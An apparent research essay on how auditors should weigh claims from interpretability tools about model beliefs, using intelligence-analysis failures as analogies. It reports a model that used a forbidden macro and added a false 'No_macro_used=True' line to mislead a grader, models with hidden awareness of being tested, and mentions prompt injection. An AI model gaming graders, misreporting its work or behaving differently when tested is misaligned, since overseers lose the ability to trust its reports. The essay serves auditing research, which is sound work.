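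When nobody can observe a belief, researchers can at least test whether a tool's readings move in the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 to strengthen or weaken its representation of being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, NLA explanations mentioned testing more often when they strengthened the representation and less often when they weakened it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, mentions of testing fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though some of the differences were within noise. These results support comparisons between evaluations but do not give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The researchers also warn that a reading of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

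A tool's letter grade should carry over to a production model only if earlier tests have covered the kinds of differences between the tested cases and the new one. If the tool has performed about equally well across several layers and several versions of a model, its grade can reasonably apply to the next version. If its accuracy varied widely from one secret or model to another, or if nobody has tested that type of question, the grade should be F. By this rule, most state claims about production models currently get an F.

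Developers could replace some of these F grades with measured ones by planting flaws in copies of the production model. They would need to use several training methods and include copies without a flaw, to count false alarms as well as misses. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* takes a step towards this by questioning an oracle, at three depths, about a model with planted suspicions of being tested. The new grades would still be based on planted flaws, and a flaw that arose by accident during ordinary training could be harder to detect.

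## Judging a single statement

A letter grade averages over all of a tool's statements of one kind, so an auditor cannot use it to decide which sentence of an explanation to believe. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge split the explanations of four public NLAs into single claims and compare each one with the text the target model had read. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet when the judge was given only an explanation, it picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

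An explanation can therefore be informative as a whole even if most of its claims fail a check. The failure rates may be somewhat too high, because a claim about what the model predicted would come next can be correct even if nothing in the text so far supports it. But an auditor who relies on a single claim will often be wrong, and needs signs of which claims are more likely to be correct.

### Themes and details

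Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extracted the claims about each document, rated how specific they were and checked them against the document. Haiku sometimes misjudged a claim, so the results are more reliable as trends than as exact rates.

Claims about a passage's theme were true more often than claims about its details. For the passage about Korean historical records, the claim "content concerns Joseon dynasty historical records" describes the theme. The false claim that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the dynasty's official annals, concerns a detail. Most false claims were similarly related to the subject but wrong about the details.

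Lek and colleagues give an example in which the details also contradict each other. The source text gave Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the man's real name. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving somebody's real name, but it gave that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". An auditor without the source could still tell that at least two of these were wrong.

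Details in an explanation may be wrong because the activation does not contain them. Dingeto trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read facts directly from the activations of a Qwen model. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%, the probes scored about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general subject. Averaging the activations over a whole passage raised the score for the subject to about 50%.

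Themes are safer than details partly because they claim less, but an auditor usually wants to know something more specific. A theme is also easy to guess from the transcript. A detail is less likely to be true, but a true one is much better evidence that the tool read something, as when an NLA names a secret word that appears nowhere in the text.

### Recurrence across tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each document and counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, the team gives more weight to a specific claim if it appears at several tokens.

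One of their audits gives an example of useful recurrence. Early snapshots of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, and the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. The researchers counted language names in five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations mentioned the right language well before each switch, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The low count for other languages matters as much as the high count for the right one, because it rules out the possibility that the explanations simply mention foreign languages often.

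Recurrence is weaker evidence when neighbouring explanations share a cause of error. Adjacent tokens have nearly the same preceding text, so a verbalizer that guesses a detail from the subject may guess the same detail several times. Repetition within one explanation is even weaker evidence, because the verbalizer can copy from snippets it has already written. For example, when Bazzani and Mossing ran an NLA on the notice about Cornell gift cards, a single explanation mentioned Loyola twice.

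A true claim about the model's state may also fail to recur, because the state may be readable at only a few tokens. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations named a model's secret word far more often at the start of its reply than elsewhere. But when a model was inventing a record, explanations from any part of the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. In the blackmail test, even when Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test, the NLA's explanations at neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion. An auditor should therefore not reject a state claim just because it appears only once.

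### Deleting or changing a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, on average, deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. An auditor could use deletion to test a single claim, but their results for individual transcripts were noisy, and they call the reconstructor a "weak per-claim verifier".

Dingeto's artificial stories include a case where the test would give the wrong result. In the story, Mia was in a forest with a compass, but the explanation put her at a market with a mirror. Changing the false place or object lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing the true name lowered it by only 0.01. The verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, so the reconstruction depended on the false words.

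Small editing mistakes can also spoil the test. One AI that Dingeto used to write the changes altered only the intended claim 68% of the time. In most other cases it also rewrote surrounding words, which made claims look about seven times as important. With a more accurate editor, whose changes were valid 99% of the time, Dingeto found that only about 2% of specific claims had a measurable effect. The same explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, so a good score for a whole explanation is almost no evidence for any one detail in it.

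### From text claims to state claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured three signs (theme, recurrence and deletion) against documents that anyone could read. They state that the results describe only false claims about the input, not claims about the model's thinking, so auditors who apply the same signs to the latter are extrapolating.

A verbalizer's accuracy about the text is some evidence of its accuracy about the model's state. The same verbalizer makes both kinds of claim, often in one sentence, and its training does nothing to make it more accurate about the state than about the text. But the two kinds of claim could fail differently, because a verbalizer can often infer a claim about the text from the subject, whereas a suspicion or an intention may be only a faint part of the activation.

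A claim that is false about the text can still be true about the model's internal state. A model that reads about Korean historical records may well represent the Joseon annals, because they are the best-known example. If so, the NLA was wrong that the passage mentioned the annals but right that the model was representing them. Counting the claim as a confabulation is correct for the text but possibly wrong for the state, and nobody can tell how often this happens.

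### Training tools to make fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between the FVE and an index combining the two problems was between 0.78 and 0.96. The FVE and the index both rose during training, so the correlation does not show that better reconstruction causes false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat rate of false claims on Claude models. Neither result supports trusting a claim more because the NLA has a high FVE.

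Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that says "horizontal" is informative, because it rules out two of the four. But the reconstructor has to return one direction, and right and left cancel out. In general, the lowest expected squared error is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all activations compatible with the text z. With or without the word "horizontal", this average is zero and the error is 2, so the verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

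The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies about halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to identify right as the correct direction, and the verbalizer is rewarded for that word. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

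| Target model | Public NLA | Standard recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful for answering questions as those from the standard recipe. However, Lek and colleagues relied on AI judges, and they acknowledge that other differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the results to the new reward alone. The reward can still favour false wording that helps the reconstructor. A sentence from a Flow-NLA is more likely to pass the check than one from the standard recipe, but most still fail.

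Dingeto's method, decodability supervision, changes the target model instead of the tool. While the target model trains, small linear probes predict chosen facts from its activations, and training penalizes the model for their errors. The model learns to keep those facts in a form that a probe can read, so an auditor can later train a fresh probe and compare its output with a verbalizer's statement.

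Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the presence of 64 common words as the chosen facts. A fresh probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for an ordinary copy of the model. Dingeto also simulated an adversary that replaced a true word in an explanation with whichever false word least worsened the reconstruction. The reconstruction penalty for these lies was about 87% smaller than for random ones, so the reconstruction score would barely have changed. The probe still detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95 on the specially trained model but was at chance on the ordinary one.

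The protection covers only the chosen facts. For words outside the list, the probe did no better than on an ordinary model. Much of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. More seriously for audits, the predictors need correct answers to learn from. Developers can supply these for words in a text, but not for a suspicion that nobody can observe. Even when the method shows that an activation contains a fact, it doesn't show whether the model uses that fact.

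### Unprompted statements and answers to questions

The references to Russian were stronger evidence because nobody had asked about Russian. An unprompted tool could have mentioned almost anything, so it is unlikely to mention the relevant idea by luck. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an activation oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian could simply give a plausible answer. That question has only two possible answers, so a guess will often be "yes".

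An open question can also be leading if it presupposes that an answer exists. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* with 250 one-sentence summaries of medical notes, each naming a patient. Three tools trained to answer questions about activations invented a name in 87% to 99% of cases and gave the right one in at most 9%. The tools had learned to answer, and a reader can't tell from the name alone whether it was invented.

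In Zhao and colleagues' method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the source text from an activation without seeing any question. A second model then answers from that reconstruction alone. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and trained the first model to favor those that preserved the text's general meaning, its details, and its names and numbers. AVPO invented a patient's name in only 10% of cases.

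An auditor can read the intermediate text to see where an answer came from. If the text contains no name, the second model must have made up any name in the answer. If the text contains the wrong name, the error came from the first step. But AVPO gave the right name only 3% of the time, so its advantage on names is that it leaves gaps instead of filling them. It did better on broader content. In the main test, its best version for Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.62 out of 1 on questions about meaning and details, compared with 0.49 for the best question-answering tool.

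AVPO's training rewards agreement with the source text, so it does not encourage reporting a belief that the text does not express. AVPO's intermediate text helps diagnose invented answers, but an auditor who has the transcript already has a better version of that text.

Cues can also shape unprompted statements. An NLA learns its style from Claude's guesses during the warm start, and *How robust are natural language autoencoders* found those guesses only somewhat robust to irrelevant statements and slanted moods. A verbalizer that habitually names a text's genre may write "benchmark", which a reader would take as a sign that the model believes it is being tested. The auditor can check for this habit by counting how often the word appears in explanations of ordinary conversations.

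The leading question may also come later, when an AI grader sorts the explanations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used a grader to answer a fixed yes-or-no question about each of 4.7 million explanations. On three datasets, the grader marked between 1.3% and 30% of explanations as being about the threat under audit. On the fourth, which contained attacks on models guarding an access code, it marked 68% to 86%. The prompts in that dataset told the model to protect the code, so an explanation could also get a "yes" when the model was simply obeying.

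### How many explanations the auditor read

A striking sentence is weaker evidence if somebody searched through hundreds of explanations to find it. If each explanation has a probability p of being a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm among n explanations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, which is about the rate Bazzani and Mossing measured, the chance of at least one occurrence is 39.5% in 50 explanations and 99.3% in 500. An investigator agent reaches 500 by reading explanations of 25 tokens in each of 20 transcripts, and every extra layer or repeated sample multiplies the total.

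The number of hits is therefore more informative than the best quotation. An auditor who checks 500 explanations can expect about five false alarms, so five or six hits would be unremarkable. Ten or more would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

The independence assumption is usually wrong, since explanations of neighbouring tokens share text and may share errors. Shared errors make a transcript less likely to contain any false alarm, but make false alarms more likely to cluster. If all 50 explanations in a transcript always agreed, only 1% of transcripts would contain a false alarm, but it would appear 50 times in each and look like strong recurrence. An auditor should count hits across separate conversations as well as across tokens.

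The best way to deal with unknown dependence between a grader's errors is to run the entire procedure on ordinary transcripts, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they measured test awareness. Their automatic grader agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 explanations. If the other 3% were independent false alarms, a procedure that flags a transcript when the grader flags any of its 50 explanations would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts. Theirs flagged 4% of coding conversations. That rate applies only to 50 explanations per transcript. If an auditor read 500 and each group of 50 behaved independently, the procedure would flag about a third of coding conversations.

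Reading fewer explanations helps if the auditor chooses them in advance. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found that an auditor could choose 5% of tokens using the structure of a chat, such as who was speaking and where a reply began. On three of the four datasets, this kept 95.8% of the success rate from reading every token. If 1% of explanations were false alarms, it would cut the expected number in a 10,000-token transcript from 100 to 5. However, the paper counted finding any explanation about the threat as a success, even if the explanation was false, so the chosen tokens could also have a higher rate of false alarms.

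Choosing the best of several explanations still leaves most of the false claims. Dingeto took five explanations of each activation and had an AI judge with access to the truth choose the best. The rate of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%. An auditor without access to the truth would presumably do worse, and would be tempted to choose the explanation that best fits their current theory.

Every quoted statement should come with the number of explanations read, the rule for choosing the tokens, the number of hits and how the quotation was chosen. An agent that does the search has to log this information, because nobody can reconstruct it from the final report. An auditor who finds an interesting phrase while exploring can keep the phrase and the token rule unchanged and count again on fresh transcripts. The new count still comes from the same tool, but no longer from a search for interesting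 phrases.

### The number before outside evidence

The number grade depends only on outside evidence, so a state claim or causal claim gets a 6 until such evidence exists, even if the claim recurs often or deleting it makes the reconstruction much worse. The auditor can use these two signs to decide which claims to check first. The signs can also improve the letter grade, but only if researchers have measured the tool's accuracy separately for claims with the same sign.

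Text claims rarely need a 6, and checking one against the transcript sometimes affects the grade of a state claim in the same sentence. If an explanation says the model is afraid of a threat the user made earlier, but the user made no threat, the transcript is outside evidence against the state claim, which should get a 4. If the false detail is incidental, such as the wrong university, the state claim stays at 6.

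The auditor can record the other signs beside the grade. An invented example is "C6 state; unprompted; 7 of 50 explanations, tokens fixed in advance; 0 of 50 on ordinary transcripts". A reader can see that the statement is a strong lead but that nothing outside the tool supports it yet.

By this rule, the NLA's claim that Opus 4.6 took its user for a Russian speaker would at first have scored a 6, although it was unprompted and appeared early and often. It was still worth following up. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

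## What counts as independent confirmation

The faulty training examples were independent evidence about the Russian replies because they would have existed whatever the NLA had produced. Other evidence only looks independent, as in circular reporting in intelligence work, where one claim reaches analysts by several routes and they count it several times.

By late 2002, US agencies had three reports from a foreign intelligence service about a deal for Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. That October, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of documents about the same deal. The documents were forgeries (one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday), and the CIA later concluded that the reports had come from the same forgeries. An analyst who took the documents as confirmation of the reports would have counted one source twice.

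### An informant called Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The service passed on his claims but would not let American officers question him. A US defence agency turned the claims into almost 100 reports in under two years. In October 2002, a US intelligence estimate attributed the claim about mobile factories to several sources. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators found no evidence of the factories.

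A US commission that examined the failure in 2005 found that the estimate had relied almost entirely on Curveball. Three other informants had each supplied one report, but one later withdrew his account and another was a known fabricator. The fabricator's report came back into use because the agency that issued it had never recalled it.

Most of the reasons for believing Curveball were not tests of his main claim. His account was detailed, and American contractors confirmed that a factory of his design would work. Several allied services agreed that his core reporting was reliable, but they were all judging the same man's story. Other intelligence confirmed that buildings he described existed. A CIA officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been there, not that he knew of any weapons work. The officer added that Curveball could have learned some of the rest from public sources.

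The same objection applies when a transcript confirms part of a verbalizer's statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task that Claude Mythos Preview had to complete without macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. NLA explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. The transcript confirms that the model used a macro and added the false line, but not that it did so to mislead a grader.

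One later check on Curveball was circular. In May 2003, the CIA cited two captured trailers as evidence of the weapons programme. Curveball looked at photographs of them and picked out parts that resembled the ones he had described. The trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

Better evidence came from people and records that did not depend on his story. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, and travel records showed he was abroad in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a weapons site. As early as 2001, satellite images had shown a wall across the route he said the trailers used, but analysts set the images aside and speculated that Iraq had put up the wall to deceive them. An auditor who takes every failed check as proof that the target model is hiding something makes a similar mistake.

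### How much a second report adds

An example with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose 5% of models have a certain flaw, and a tool reports it in 60% of the models that have it and 15% of those that don't. Of 8,000 models, 400 have the flaw, and the tool reports it in 240 of them. It also reports the flaw in 1,140 of the 7,600 models that don't have it. So 240 of its 1,380 reports are correct, or about 17%.

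The same calculation is shorter with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 0.60/0.15 = 4. Before the report, the odds of a flaw are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, so the probability of a flaw is now 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%.

Suppose a second tool of the same quality also reports the flaw, and its errors are independent of the first tool's. It confirms 60% of the 240 true reports, which is 144, and 15% of the 1,140 false ones, which is 171. The flaw is real in 144 of these 315 cases, or about 46%. The second report multiplies the odds of 4 to 19 by another 4, giving 16 to 19.

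Finally, suppose the second tool copies the first tool's report 80% of the time and judges independently the other 20%. If the first tool reported a real flaw, the second reports it too with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.92. If the first report was false, the second repeats it with probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.83. The second report's likelihood ratio is therefore only 0.92/0.83, or about 1.11, so the probability of a flaw rises from 17% to 19%.

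| What the auditor has | Odds of a flaw multiplied by | Probability of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 | 5% |
| A report from one tool | 4 | 17% |
| Reports from two independent tools | 4 × 4 | 46% |
| Reports from one tool and another that copies it 80% of the time | 4 × 1.11 | 19% |
| A report from one tool and none from the other | 4 × 0.47 | 9% |

The last row is the same whether or not the second tool copies. A copying tool can disagree with the first only when it makes its own judgement, so its disagreement counts as much as an independent tool's (0.40/0.85, or 0.47). But about 14 such copying tools would all have to agree to add as much as one independent tool's agreement. When tools are closely related, an auditor should therefore pay more attention to a disagreement than to an agreement.

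Audit tools rarely copy each other literally, but a shared cause of error has the same effect. Two accurate tools will often agree, so frequent agreement does not prove that they share a cause of error. To check whether the tools make the same mistakes, auditors can run both on models without the flaw and look only at those where the first tool raised a false alarm. With the numbers above, an independent second tool would also report a flaw in 15% of these cases, and the copying tool in 83%. This check takes many models, since 100 without the flaw would produce only about 15 false alarms.

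Auditors can use a similar comparison to check whether a tool provides any information beyond the transcript. Denamganaï describes work by Parrack and colleagues, who judged deception probes by how much a monitor improved when it could see the probe's scores as well as the text. The improvement was weak, and the scores made the monitor worse on one dataset where the text alone was enough to determine which statements were true.

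### What audit tools have in common

Verbalizers that read the same activation are all limited by what it contains. A model can draw directly on its processing of earlier tokens, so information can affect its later behaviour without passing through the one activation that an NLA reads. If that happens, every tool reading that activation will miss the information, so three tools finding nothing is not independent confirmation that the model isn't using it.

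Oracles and NLAs also usually start from the target model's weights, so they have its knowledge and its expectations about what usually goes together. Denamganaï acknowledges that the experiments on the Qwen NLA do not separate the verbalizer's expectations from the target's. Because of this shared origin, oracles may also lack the immunity to collusion that *Telling FIBS* (2026) attributes to probes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some oracles by training NLA verbalizers to answer questions, and such an oracle would be a poor check on the NLA it came from.

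Related tools can also miss the same things. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles trained on a secret-keeping model had a blind spot for its secret. Two oracles trained on the same model would probably share that blind spot, so if neither mentioned a secret, the auditor should not count this as two findings. In the same study, probes identified the secrets almost perfectly from the target models' activations. But they were trained and tested on the same fine-tuned models, so they may have learned to recognise each model instead of its secret word.

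A tool may not provide independent confirmation if its training text overlaps with the other evidence. In earlier research on an auditing game about reward-model errors, an investigator agent succeeded when its SAE had been trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way of searching the training data. If so, the documents behind a suspicious feature would not independently confirm it, because the auditor would have found the same documents twice.

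NLAs for different models can agree because both summarise the same text. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the warm-start summaries for the Claude NLAs, so those NLAs may also share its guesses about what a model would be thinking. Denamganaï describes an experiment in which Anurin gave explanations from one model's verbalizer to another model's reconstructor. This worked fairly well, though the loss in performance was equivalent to undoing 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Anurin attributes much of the NLAs' success at reconstruction to obvious summaries of the text the model had read.

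The AI that checks an explanation may also come from the same family. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, Claude models wrote the warm-start summaries, judged whether the NLA's claims were true, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and judged whether the rewrites succeeded. If Claude models share a mistaken idea of what a test looks like, the same error could appear in several of these steps. The researchers checked two of their graders by hand, one for test awareness and one for audit reports, which gives those two steps some protection.

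The NLA's own reconstructor is among the least independent checks, because it was trained on explanations from the verbalizer it would be checking. Its usual score barely distinguishes true claims from false ones. Denamganaï found that a small classifier trained on the reconstructor's output could separate original explanations from ones with cosmetic changes, achieving 0.903 compared with 0.533 for the usual score. The reconstruction may therefore contain useful information that the usual score doesn't capture, but Denamganaï has not yet tested the classifier on false claims.

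Asking the target model to explain itself has a similar problem. Šekrst and Geld compare NLA explanations with models' written reasoning and with human introspection, where the reasons people report can differ from what produced their behaviour. A target model and a verbalizer may agree simply because both give the most natural-sounding reason.

### Ranking the kinds of confirmation

This proposed ranking runs from the least to the most independent evidence. The order is approximate because independence depends on how the auditor carries out each check.

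| Evidence | What it usually shares with the verbalizer | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Another verbalizer | The activation, the target's weights and often training text | A state claim, weakly |
| SAE features | The activation | The theme of a state claim |
| An attribution graph | The target's activations, but from many layers and tokens | A claim about which features affected an output |
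| An intervention on activations | The reconstructor, if it supplies the change | A causal claim |
| Training data | The hypothesis that guided the search | A claim about how a behaviour arose |
| Behaviour when the prompt changes | The hypothesis that guided the choice of change | A claim about what in the prompt affects the behaviour |

SAE features provide more independent confirmation than another verbalizer does, because an SAE does not write sentences and cannot draw on a language model's general knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between the features and NLA explanations, but the explanations were often more specific. For example, a feature for deception would support an explanation's claim that the subject is deception, but not its account of who was deceiving whom.

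An attribution graph estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The researchers used one to support part of their account of the rigged arithmetic tool. The graph involves no verbalizer, but an auditor still depends on the features' labels to read it.

An intervention can be less independent than it looks. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". NLA explanations mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers edited an explanation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts into activations, then added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings became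 "mouse" and "house".

This is evidence that the activation at the line break can affect the rhyme, but the added difference might have made the word "mouse" more likely whatever the model had been planning. The steering also worked only about half the time and sometimes gave odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation instead of adding to it did not change Opus's rhyme. It did work consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

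Evidence can be independent without bearing on the auditor's claim. Training data may explain why a model behaves strangely in general, but it cannot show what the model represented at a particular token. Behaviour is the most independent evidence in the table, but several internal states could produce the same behaviour. An auditor therefore needs to ask what each check would have shown if the verbalizer's statement were false.

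### The switch to Russian

Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt containing the word "vodka", an obvious possible cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

This test used only the model's behaviour, so it did not depend on the NLA. It shows that the model did not need the word "vodka" to switch languages. It also fits the NLA's early mentions of Russian, but it does not show what they meant. The model could have represented a Russian-speaking user or only been preparing to write in Russian.

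The faulty training data, which paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, supports the first reading better. To predict those responses, a model would have to guess the original language from small cues in the English, so this training would encourage it to represent something like the user's native language.

The researchers found this data by following up on the NLA's explanation, so the discovery is less independent than it first appears. A large training set contains many kinds of error, and a determined search might find examples that fit a false explanation too. Suppose such a search would succeed 90% of the time if the faulty data caused the switching, and 45% of the time if something else did. Finding the data would then support the explanation with a likelihood ratio of only 2.

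An auditor could strengthen the case by checking which languages the faulty examples used. If the model switched to Russian and Arabic but never to Italian, faulty examples should be common in the first two languages and rare in the third. A better test would be to remove the faulty examples, retrain the model and see whether the switching stopped.

On the existing evidence, the claim that the model represented Russian before it replied deserves a 2, because two kinds of outside evidence support it. The claim that faulty data caused the switching also deserves a 2, and would need the retraining experiment, or something similar, to get a 1.

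An auditor should also record whether the hypothesis or the NLA's output came first. In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48 to a problem although its own working gave 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised problems with wrong answers when they used NLAs to investigate. Someone who expects signs of memorisation may find them in ambiguous text. An auditor who starts with a hypothesis should write down, before reading the output, which phrases would count for or against it.

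### Editing the reward

In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged the resulting change over five explanations and repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations.

The edit named no number, so it avoids the main weakness of the rabbit experiment. But a random vector is an easy control to beat, since most random changes to an activation have no particular meaning. A harder control would be an equally large edit to an unrelated claim in the same explanation.

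The experiment shows that the difference between the reconstructor's activations for "reward" and "penalty" can affect the answer, but not that the verbalizer found the reward in the target's activation. The reconstructor turns the two words into different activations whether or not the target's activation contained anything about a reward, so the edit might have worked even if the verbalizer had guessed.

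Simpler evidence also shows that the reward affected the answer. Without the formula that rewarded even numbers, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked. With it, the model almost always gave an even one, and larger rewards produced more even numbers. This comparison required no verbalizer, reconstructor or AI judge. Together with the edit, the comparison justifies a 1 for the claim that the promised reward pushed the model towards even numbers. The 1 applies only to this setting, because the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and on how the model was run.

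The same explanations suggested that the model suspected it was in an alignment test. Neither the edit nor the comparison tested this claim, so it stays at 6.

### Unspoken test awareness

Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made three changes that should raise or lower this belief in Opus 4.6 and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed in the same direction.

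Anthropic's researchers first compared tests with real use. NLA-measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on a well-known set of coding problems and 16% on a test of destructive actions, compared with less than 1% in ordinary conversations. In transcripts of real coding work, the rate was 4%, which the researchers treat as an approximate noise floor.

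That 4% comes from two transcripts out of 50. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate of 6% or 8% on an evaluation may not differ from the rate on real coding work. Rates of 26% are harder to attribute to chance. However, test transcripts often look like tests, and a verbalizer could recognise this from the text recovered from the activation. Some explanations named the benchmark or described its format, but someone reading the transcript might have done the same.

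Second, the researchers changed the activations. They computed the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those for a matching control prompt. Adding or subtracting this difference moved the NLA's mentions of testing in the expected direction, even on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test. This is good evidence that the explanations respond to the activations and do not simply repeat a habit of the verbalizer. It does not show that the explanations were accurate before the researchers intervened, because the NLA may have detected the change they added.

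The third change was to make the test prompts more realistic, which never increased the mentions of testing. In one case, Claude turned a formal multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. This check does not alter the activations directly, but the new prompts look less like exam questions, so mentions of testing would fall if the model became less suspicious or if the NLA were only describing the type of text.

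All three checks used the same NLA and the same kind of AI grader, so they are three tests of a single source. Their weaknesses differ, so the combined result is stronger than any one of them. But the NLA may mention testing whenever the model represents the idea of a test, whether or not the model believes it is in one, and this would also explain all three results. The two flagged coding transcripts are what one would expect under this explanation, since both were conversations about designing evaluations.

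The researchers do not claim that their measure is calibrated, so an auditor can use it to tell that one evaluation probably arouses more suspicion than another, but not to tell whether a particular sentence, such as "this feels like a constructed scenario", is true.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* gives a reason for caution about single cases. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. On one benchmark, the sign appeared in 11.7% of answers. The rate rose to 70.8% when the prompt described an evaluation and fell to 0.3% when the prompt denied that there was one.

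The researchers also shifted the model's activations along a direction associated with test awareness. On the same benchmark, shifting them one way raised the rate to 56.4%, and shifting them the other way lowered it to 0.2%. But the same direction predicted which prompts would produce the sign no better than chance (AUC 0.494). A direction can therefore change a model's test awareness in the expected way and still be useless for detecting that awareness in a particular conversation.

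Other tools did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The best oracle setting had a median AUC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. The same model without oracle training reached 0.580, also at its best setting, so the training added little. The best probe reached 0.661. The Jacobian Lens, which translates an activation into probabilities for words, reached 0.717.

These results come from one model, and the sign may not track every kind of suspicion. It appeared mostly in response to the format of exam-like questions and seldom to cues that a request was a safety test. The study also did not include NLAs, which may do better. Researchers could find out by running an NLA on this model with the prompts that produce the sign and checking whether its explanations mention testing.

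## Comparing rival explanations of a model's behaviour

Evidence that is independent of a verbalizer can still fit several explanations of what a model did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that deletes important material. The model may be working against its users, or it may have misunderstood them or received conflicting instructions.

Sometimes the right explanation is one the auditor has not thought of. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a harmless explanation. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers had put fake defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception, but Anthropic found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions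 in text a model reads, and that its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour is harmless.

### Heuer's eight steps

Intelligence analysts have a procedure for comparing explanations, called the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Its inventor, Richards Heuer, was a CIA operations officer from 1951 to 1975 and then worked on the agency's analytic methods, according to the CIA's *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) republishes articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, and its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the procedure into eight steps.

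Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. It often does, but the analyst never finds out that much of the same evidence would support other answers too. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) requires the analyst to compare all the answers at once, and to do so on paper, because few people can keep several hypotheses in mind and remember how each item of evidence bears on them.

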